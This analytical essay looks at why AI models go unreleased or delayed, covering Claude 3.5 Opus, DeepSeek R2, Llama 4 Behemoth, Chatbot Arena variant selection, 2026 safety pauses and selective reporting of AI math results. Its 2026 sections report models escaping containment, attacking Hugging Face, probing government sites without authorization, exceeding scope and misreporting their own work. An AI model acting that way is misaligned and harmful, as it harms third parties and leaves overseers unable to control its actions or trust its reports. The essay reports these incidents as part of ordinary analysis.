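| Serving cost | A model of similar size goes on sale once cheaper or better-suited chips arrive |
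| Use as a teacher | Staff or a technical report describe it; a smaller model improves sharply while its pretraining stays the same |
| Renaming | A later model has the same size and training data that end at about the same date |
| Hardware trouble | The developer changes chips and then releases a comparable model |
| Safety | The developer publishes its risk findings, or releases the model once safeguards are ready |

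Safety is the easiest of these explanations to set aside for 3.5 Opus. None of the accounts from 2024 mentions it, and when Anthropic later withheld Mythos for safety reasons, it said so publicly. Mike Krieger, who had led the company's Labs project, said that staff believed they should be able to release a Mythos-class model safely and that it was "bad" they hadn't yet, according to Sources' *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*. There are also no reports of hardware trouble during the training of 3.5 Opus.

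Opus 4 can't simply be Claude 3.5 Opus under a new name, though Anthropic could have built it by training the older model further. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the company's publicly released models, includes 3.5 Haiku and both 3.5 Sonnets but no 3.5 Opus. The next Opus arrived with Claude 4 on May 22, 2025. According to Wikipedia, Claude 4's training data end in March 2025, five months after 3.5 Opus disappeared from the models page.

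Serving cost is the best-supported explanation, because Bloomberg's source and SemiAnalysis both mention it even though they disagree about the model's quality. Serving may have been expensive because of a hardware shortage. The LessWrong post's author guesses that the first Opus 4 models were slow and expensive because Anthropic did not yet have enough of the Amazon systems suited to models of that size, which Amazon was still installing during 2025. If so, the shortage would have been worse in 2024.

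It is fairly safe to conclude that Anthropic trained a 3.5 Opus and that cost was a large part of why it never went on sale. Whether the model fell short of the scaling law is close to an open question, because one anonymous source supports one side and one unsourced article supports the other. The model is therefore weak evidence for the plateau that commentators saw in late 2024. The teacher story is somewhat less likely than not, since Amodei's denial, read naturally, covers it and nobody has confirmed it on the record.

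The reporting supports hardware trouble as the cause of R2's delay, but it explains less well why the model never appeared. Once DeepSeek was training on Nvidia chips, Huawei's chips were no longer an obstacle to finishing the model. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek renamed it, putting the work intended for R2 into V3.1, V4 or both. But outsiders would see much the same thing if results on the Nvidia chips had been disappointing or if DeepSeek had dropped the project. No report suggests that DeepSeek withheld R2 for safety or kept it as a teacher model.

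The evidence therefore supports moderate confidence that DeepSeek tried and failed to train R2 on Ascend chips. It does not justify assuming that a finished R2 exists, and a run stopped by hardware trouble is not evidence about scaling. If DeepSeek published a technical account tracing V4's base model back to the R2 project, it would be much more likely that R2 was renamed than that any of the alternatives is true.

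## Meta's Llama 4: a model praised in public and shelved, and variants tested in private

Anthropic and DeepSeek published no test results for the models that failed to appear. Meta did publish results for Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training the model, but never released it. There was also a less visible kind of selection in the months before the Llama 4 launch, when Meta apparently tested 27 anonymous variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that keeps the scores of unreleased models private.

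### What Meta announced about Behemoth

On April 5, 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. All three used a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, with 288 billion active per token, compared with Maverick's 400 billion and 17 billion. Meta called Behemoth "among the world's smartest LLMs" and reported that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several mathematics and science benchmarks, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Meta did not release Behemoth then, because it was still training.

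Meta had already used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick, which learned partly from Behemoth's outputs during pretraining. Meta said in the launch announcement that this substantially improved Maverick's quality. SemiAnalysis had made a similar claim about Claude 3.5 Opus, but without naming a source.

### From delay to abandonment

Less than six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth. According to the syndicated text, Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), Meta originally planned to release the model in April, at its first AI conference for developers. Engineers were struggling to improve it significantly, and staff doubted that the gains over earlier versions justified a public release. investingLive's *Meta delays rollout of flagship AI model amid internal performance concerns* (2025) adds that insiders blamed training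 problems.

Meta's internal release date for Behemoth had slipped to June and then to "fall or later". Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date and did not comment on the story. Senior executives reportedly blamed the team that had built the Llama 4 models.

In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance. Analytics India Magazine reported that teams had stopped testing the model after Meta set up a new superintelligence laboratory in June. Leading members of the laboratory, including Meta's new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a closed model. By August the Times was reporting that Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch, according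 to Slashdot's summary, *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025).

Meta appears never to have formally cancelled the model. Its July statement, quoted in full in Siegler's *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, neither confirmed nor denied the report. A spokesperson said that the company would keep releasing leading open models and added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically". Meta came closest to an admission a year after the launch, when, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it described its next models as a way to catch up after the Llama 4 family fell significantly behind. The claim that Meta abandoned Behemoth therefore rests on unnamed people who spoke to reporters, but it is very likely true, since the model still hasn't been released.

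After the delays, critics inside and outside Meta asked whether large models had reached a performance plateau, according to Crouse (2025) in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*. Behemoth is weak evidence of a plateau, because it probably wasn't an especially large run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Meta said its Llama 4 data contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth was trained on about that many, its pretraining took roughly 5 × 10^25 operations, around a quarter of the rough estimate for GPT-4.5.

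GPT-4.5 had improved on its predecessors at that larger size. When a smaller run disappoints, the cause is more likely to be the data, the training methods or the organisation. Siegler blames Llama 4's problems partly on the departure of many people who had started the project. Newly hired leaders made the decision to start again, and they might have preferred their own design even if the mediocre model they inherited could have been improved.

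### Scores that nobody outside could check

The April scores and the insiders' disappointment could both be accurate, because a model can lead its class on mathematics and science questions and still be a poor product. Meta claimed state-of-the-art performance for Behemoth only among "non-reasoning models", and the rivals it named did not include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model then at the top of Chatbot Arena.

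A developer that reports on an unreleased model chooses the tests, the rival models, the prompts and the saved copy of the model that it scores. Once outsiders have the model, they can run tests that the developer left out, or write new questions that the model cannot have seen in training. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a DeepLearning.AI article, could attribute the Llama 4 results only to tests performed by Meta, and nobody outside Meta ever got the chance to repeat the tests on Behemoth. Because outsiders cannot check the results of an unreleased model, LMArena, the organisation that ran Chatbot Arena, publishes scores only for models that the public can use.

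Outside checks revealed that Meta had advertised Maverick with a score from a customized version. Its announcement gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model. That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but users soon noticed that the Maverick they could download lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. It added the downloadable version to the ranking and published more than 2,000 of the contests for review. Meta had labelled the ranked model experimental, so the score wasn't false, but it was for a different version from the one customers got.

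### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into scores. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the time.

At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few companies had an unfair advantage on this ranking because they could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete there, as the paper acknowledges. They had become suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few contests.

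The study drew on about two million contests and covered 243 models from 42 providers. The published records leave out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models "Who are you?" and assigned each to the company named in its answer. This method identified 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, and none from academic laboratories. A separate ranking for models that interpret images had another 16 from Meta, for a total of 43.

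The count is approximate because a model's statement about its origin can be wrong, especially if its developer trained it on another company's outputs. For seven of Meta's 27 variants, codenamed unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, the attribution rests on only one to four recorded answers each. The 27 may also have included versions of more than one Llama 4 model. Above all, Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they couldn't tell how much Meta had gained from choosing among the variants, or whether the experimental Maverick was one of them.

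To estimate the possible gain, they submitted models of their own, starting with two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other developers' models could fit between them on the ranking. They then submitted two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere had considered strong candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

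The 17-point gap in the first pair is ordinary noise. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, and if these are the usual 95% intervals, identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. Because the ranking is crowded, noise of this size can move a model several places. The 38-point gap in the second pair is a little over twice its standard error, which suggests that one version was better at winning votes. If so, a company that published the better score would be reporting a real difference.

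Private tests can also help a company by supplying it with users' questions. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model on different mixtures of data and compared them with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site. The Cohere model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't carry over directly to votes by people.

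### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the charge of favouritism. LMArena wrote that any provider could submit as many private variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It said it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

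Only part of the practice had been explicitly disclosed. LMSYS (2024), the group then in charge of the ranking, had publicly posted a March 2024 policy that limited the ranking to models other people could use. LMArena was right that it had published its approach to unreleased models. But in the same reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that providers could test several variants, implying that the old one had not. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included such a statement.

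The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tested variants with scores spread around 1200 and kept the best. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points for twenty in the main text. LMArena objected that the result depended on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated scores. It estimated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also argued that a good ranking should help companies find their best model.

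### How much the best of 27 gains

Best-of-N selection means making N attempts and reporting only the highest score. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants. Their scores will still differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes. If the scores are normally distributed, about one in 44 will be more than two standard deviations above the average, so there is nearly an even chance that at least one of the 27 will be. On average, the highest score will be almost exactly two standard deviations above the variants' true level.

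The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* supplies the standard deviation. A vote between equally good models is like a coin toss, and after n votes the resulting noise in the score is 347.4/√n points. That gives 11.0 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The margins of error on the Aya models fit the first figure well. Multiplying the noise by the expected height of the maximum gives the false gain:

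| Identical variants tested | Highest score, in standard deviations above the true level | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, the company would publish a score about 13 points too high. The shortcut formula that Singh and colleagues use, √(2 ln N), would give 16 points because it overstates the maximum for so few variants. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants is somewhat below the 14 in the table. All of these figures are far below 100 points, so LMArena was right that noise alone cannot produce a gain that large. Thirteen points would raise a model's apparent win rate against an equal rival only from 50% to about 52%, but it could still change the model's rank, since four models fitted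 into the 17-point gap between the identical Aya copies.

New votes reduce or remove this error. If the company's chosen variant receives another 3,000 votes after release and LMArena pools them with the old ones, the expected false gain falls by half. If LMArena counts only the new votes, the expected false gain disappears.

Real variants differ in quality because developers deliberately give them different data and training. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues, and each variant again receives 3,000 votes. The combined standard deviation of true quality and noise is √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points. The highest of 27 scores would then be about 42 points above the average variant, with about 38 of those points reflecting a real advantage and 4 reflecting luck. The larger the true differences are, the more likely the top-scoring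 variant is to be one of the best.

The paper's formula counts the whole 42 points as bias, which is misleading for a customer who gets the chosen variant, because Arena's voters do prefer that model. LMArena's defence is sound if the company releases the version it tested. With Maverick, Meta advertised one version and offered another for download.

The 38 points are a bigger problem for someone comparing companies. A developer with 27 attempts can outrank one with a single attempt even if its typical model is worse, as another of the paper's simulations illustrates. The gain also may not carry over to difficult work. If Arena's visitors reward long, friendly answers, a company that picks among 27 variants by their votes will partly be selecting for length and friendliness. More votes won't correct this, because they come from the same kind of visitor.

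### What the rules require now

LMArena, now called Arena, had promised to mark scores as provisional if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the rules dated April 30, 2026, in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena goes further to address noise, marking the score of any model tested anonymously before its release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. A company that wants a score for an early release must also confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will offer the public. Arena removes the model if the two differ, which would cover a repeat of the Maverick episode.

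Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further, by publishing every variant's score permanently and capping the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow several variants and private results, with no fixed cap on variants. Arena tells users that a codenamed model's score joins the public ranking only if the model also meets the developer's own criteria for release. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* gives a rough overall denominator, counting more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. But a reader who sees a new model at the top of the ranking still cannot tell whether it was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

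## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: pauses and cancellations announced for safety reasons

Meta never publicly confirmed that it had dropped Behemoth, but OpenAI and Anthropic were much more open about the work they interrupted in 2026. Between July and the end of November, they acknowledged five pauses or delays in training and one cancelled release, citing safety each time.

### OpenAI's summer pause and the Astra delay

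In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On August 7 OpenAI gave a separate reason for slowing down. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, an unreleased model, had shown such strong hacking ability in tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" rating. That is the most serious level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it was also pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The company gave the news to Axios first. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily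 informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation it covered.

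Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, pointed out that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. However, OpenAI had already committed in its framework to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, so part of the slowdown followed from an earlier promise.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its new safeguards good enough for release, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the launch had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

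### A run that OpenAI would not resume, and a cancelled release

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Within hours it announced that it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

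The immediate cause of the pause was that an internal research model gained unauthorized internet access on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company would not resume training that model and planned a fresh run with better alignment. Developers very rarely announce that they have abandoned a particular run, but OpenAI did so within a week of the incident. Outsiders can't use the announcement to estimate progress unless OpenAI also publishes the run's size and the model's scores.

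OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the incident and less than a week after the announcement. It did not disclose this until October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Until then, anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have thought training was still paused.

OpenAI had meanwhile cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on September 28, and OpenAI then confirmed it to Reuters. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". According to the Journal, it was also more deceptive and sometimes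 misreported what it had done. OpenAI chose to focus on making later models safer, and by November it had a GPT-6.2 Astra. Like Claude 3.5 Opus, version 6.1 is missing from its product line, but OpenAI has publicly explained why.

### Anthropic's two interruptions

Around the time of Astra's release, Anthropic said that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that both companies were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock market listings and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety.

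Anthropic's other interruption affected pretraining. In an essay of November 30, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and "the quality of its alignment". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei adds that no incident had prompted the delay.

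Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) mentions another new rule, which requires the company to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

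Anthropic had probably referred to the delay publicly before the essay. Six days earlier, a spokesperson mentioned delays to pretraining "for a recent model" when Axios asked for comment on a story based on unnamed insiders. Companies seldom say in advance when pretraining will begin, so outsiders would have had little chance of noticing the delay themselves.

### Who revealed the delays

Most of the delays and shortfalls that insiders blamed on weak results, high costs or hardware became public in a different way.

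| Project | Main reason reported | How it first became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training pause, July 2026 | Safety | Company |
| Astra slowdown, August 2026 | Safety | Company |
| Anthropic training pause, summer 2026 | Safety | Company, afterwards |
| OpenAI training pause, September 2026 | Safety | Company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety | Press report, which the company confirmed |
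| Anthropic pretraining delay, November 2026 | Safety | Company, probably first in reply to a reporter |
| Arrakis, 2023 | Missed efficiency goal | Press report |
| Orion, 2024 | Gains too small for the cost | Unnamed insiders |
| Google's next Gemini, 2024 | Results below internal expectations | Press report |
| Claude 3.5 Opus, 2024 | Gains too small for the size and cost | Unnamed insiders |
| DeepSeek R2, 2025 | Hardware trouble | Unnamed insiders |
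| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | Gains too small to justify release | Unnamed insiders |

The companies were the first to disclose five of the six safety cases and none of the other six. This fits the idea that developers announce delays for safety, while delays for weak performance leak. But all the safety cases come from five months of 2026 and all the others from earlier years, so the difference could partly reflect a general change in how much companies disclose. The table also leaves out any delays of either kind that stayed secret.

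GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest exception on the safety side, because the newspaper reported its cancellation first. OpenAI might have announced it anyway, since its head of safety was willing to discuss it on the record. Companies don't always report safety problems promptly either. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and the authorities didn't hear about it until September.

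Companies have also admitted weaknesses, but they have done so late. Meta's concession about Llama 4 and OpenAI's pretraining figures for GPT-4.5 both came out in 2026, when each company had newer models to promote.

Wanting to look responsible is only one possible cause of this pattern. OpenAI could hardly have counted on Hugging Face, a separate company, to stay silent, whereas a disappointing pretraining run harms nobody outside the developer. Developers that want their rivals to slow down also need to announce their own slowdowns. Jakub Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to build tools for "coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries", as Forlini reports.

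The two kinds of delay are not always easy to tell apart. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both a safety problem and a poor product, and a business customer might reject it for either reason. OpenAI could truthfully have said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not reliable enough to sell. When a model fails in several ways, its developer has some freedom to choose which failure to name, and safety is usually the more respectable reason to give.

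### A costly admission, or an advertisement

A safety announcement is informative if a company with no real concern would lose a lot by making the same one. OpenAI's August pause meets this standard fairly well, because it interrupted work on models that were close to launch while Anthropic was competing for the same customers. *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026), a commentary on the announcement, says earlier safety delays "felt more like flexing muscles at a launch event", with a laboratory showing off a danger and pushing the release back by two weeks. It gives more weight to halting the training itself. SmarterX, an AI news site, called the announcement one of the clearest public admissions that the laboratories were straining to control their models.

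Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The effect on a forecast is much smaller. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, so six weeks is about a fifth of a doubling, or roughly 15% growth in task length at most. The effect would be smaller if the company made useful progress on capabilities during the delay.

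The same announcements also serve as advertising. *Path to Astra*, published two days before the model's launch, reported a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, gave examples of Astra finding unknown ones, and called the model "our most aligned model to date". The August announcement of the pause had ended by claiming that the capabilities of frontier models were "rapidly accelerating". A reader could learn from either text that OpenAI was being careful and that it had something powerful to sell. Astra could be both dangerous and impressive, but an investor who hears only about delays caused by models being too powerful will overrate the company.

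The GPT-6.1 Astra case is much harder to explain as advertising. Jain did mention an improvement, but a model that deceives its users is embarrassing. This was also the case that the press revealed first. Still, if OpenAI announced only flattering problems, it would not have volunteered that it was abandoning the September run. Self-interest probably affects which safety problems companies publicise and how they describe them, without explaining every disclosure.

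Sceptics have also questioned whether the pauses were as great a sacrifice as they seem. In September Altman was discussing a voluntary slowdown with staff while demand for Astra was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) pointed out that the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that is short of chips can use those freed by a training pause to serve paying customers. This reduces the financial cost of a pause, but it doesn't show that the shortage caused the pause later that month, which followed a specific incident.

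Readers of StanislavKrym's post had a similar argument about Anthropic. Archimedes asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since the company might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to their later training as part of a normal cycle. RogerDearnaley answered that Anthropic was taking other costly steps, including moving researchers to safety work. Jacob Young thought someone would blow the whistle if the public statement were a cover for continuing to race.

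Archimedes's suspicion is reasonable, because a gap between two pretraining runs looks the same from outside whatever the reason for it. The transfer of staff is better evidence than the delay because it takes people away from advancing the models at any point in the training cycle, although outsiders have only the company's word for the transfer too. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, so the November delay was not made to fulfil that promise. This makes the delay somewhat more informative about what the company's leaders believed.

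Other critics accepted that the pauses were real but thought they fell short. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan they were "a good first step". He wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, rather than ad hoc decisions. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, welcomed the summer pauses but hoped that next time companies would act before they lost control of a model. According to Amodei, Anthropic did so with its November delay.

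### Stronger models that stay inside the companies

Selective announcement can also hide successes. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 24 that both companies had internal models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. The article's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

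OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having much stronger models.

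Two dozen informants are far better support than the few behind the stories about Claude 3.5 Opus and R2. But many of them may want AI development to slow down, which would give them a reason to stress how powerful the models are. "Far more powerful" is also not a measurement. The best public evidence is that Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It is therefore well established that much stronger internal models exist, but not how much stronger they are.

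Astra is a rare case where outsiders can date such a gap. OpenAI concluded on August 6 that the model might be at the Critical level and released it on September 3, so for at least four weeks the company had a more capable model than any available to the public. Observers knew this at the time only because OpenAI told them. They also learned of Anthropic's Model 2 from the company itself, but the models in Mills's story have no names or published scores.

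A model's failure to appear is now much weaker evidence that it disappointed its makers than it was in 2024, when observers tended to draw that conclusion. In late September 2026, OpenAI's unreleased models included a research model whose training it had abandoned after an incident and a GPT-6.1 Astra that behaved worse than its predecessor. A few weeks earlier, they had included Astra itself, a large advance. Someone who could see only OpenAI's products would have had the same evidence about all three.

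The gap could become permanent. According to Mills, people inside and outside the two companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Public test scores would then cover only the systems that the companies still chose to sell. If those scores levelled off, it could mean either that training had stopped producing better models or that the companies were no longer releasing them.

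## Mathematics: solved problems announced with and without the number attempted

Outsiders cannot count the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have not released, so they cannot work out what share disappointed. Selective announcement is easier to study in mathematics, where an attempt means giving a model an open problem rather than training a new model. Several groups have published both how many problems they tried and how many they solved.

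In a social media post of January 17, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that someone who applies an AI tool to an open problem and gets nowhere has little reason to report it, and that a report of failure is less likely to spread than a report of success. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom cite the lecture in *FrontierMath Erdős* and call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator".

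### Counts that included the failures

In his post, Tao recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both the successes and the failures when people give open problems to the best language models. Many of the problems come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left hundreds of questions of very uneven difficulty. Tao put the success rate on them at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 still open, that comes to perhaps six to a dozen solutions. Anyone who hears only about those could think that the models succeed regularly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported the database's low rate alongside a new success, which Tao called perhaps the least ambiguous case yet of AI solving an open problem. He added that the successes were concentrated among the easiest problems and did not suggest that the median one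 was within reach.

In an earlier count, published in November 2025, Tao and three co-authors reported how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by trial and error, did on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on it in several. Matching a record is useful evidence about a tool, but it doesn't produce a new theorem. The problems were mainly search problems, in which a computer can score every candidate answer, so the result can't be summarized as a single success rate.

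The number of problems solved can need as much care as the number attempted. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-writing agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then translated into a formal language. The agent settled nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom found that these nine statements belonged to seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes weaker variants. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. Two others remain open because it had settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

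Companies have published complete counts too, at least when somebody else chose the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet made public. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* covers its attempts at all ten. The company thought at least five were probably correct, and it withdrew its initial confidence in another after experts commented. In a second round the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and on seven of the ten problems at least one system received a passing grade. That figure takes the best of four attempts on each problem, so it overstates what a user of any one system could expect.

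### OpenAI's ten advances

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, the model OpenAI released a month later as GPT-6 Astra. The results included better limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of a long-standing conjecture of Alain Connes, and solutions to three Erdős problems. OpenAI published manuscripts, machine-checkable proofs and the model's account of how it reached each solution.

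OpenAI did not give the number of problems attempted. Its page calls the ten solved problems "a selection", so it doesn't give the full number of successes either. By OpenAI's estimate, the "total number of tokens" behind these solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000 if charged at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. Read literally, this is about $200 per problem. Willison (2026) took it to mean up to $2,000 for each, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. On either reading, the estimate covers only solved problems.

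Three weeks later, the mathematician Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), passed on a rumour in *OpenAI, updated* that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems" to get its ten solutions. Calegari did not know how well informed the source was, but thought the number was within the expected range. If it is right and there were no other successes, the model solved 2% of the problems it was given. If the failures also cost as much as the successes, the price per solution was fifty times the advertised one, or about $10,000 on the literal reading and up to $100,000 on Willison's.

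Both assumptions may be wrong. A reader of the blog had heard that OpenAI had plenty of unreleased results, which would raise the success rate, and Calegari could not say how that affected the figure. Failed attempts also often cost more than successful ones, because a model that finds a proof can stop early.

### A list fixed in advance

A month after the ten advances, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, released a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. They designed it to supply what such announcements leave out. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and apparently hardest, and included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Because he chose them before any model ran, nobody could drop the failures from the list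 afterwards.

Each conjecture then had to be written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Fifty were available in Lean from a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. Adamczewski and Bloom had AI translate the other 18, and Bloom compared each translation with the original. A model can succeed by proving or disproving a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

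Adamczewski and Bloom let every model try each conjecture once, and limited each try to $300 and 72 hours of work. They supplied mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no human help or internet access. A separate program then checked each submission in an isolated environment and accepted only a complete proof of the exact statement, with no added assumptions.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures (3%). OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 settled none. Astra also disproved Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count that result because the attempt cost $405, though a company would probably have led its press release with it.

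Two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with an underlying rate from about 0.4% to 10%. A model that could solve 3% of such problems would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of scoring zero, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than the other four models. Repeated attempts give stronger evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra the two conjectures again, and it settled one in all six attempts and the other in all four. No attempt cost more than $271. The other models had each failed on both conjectures.

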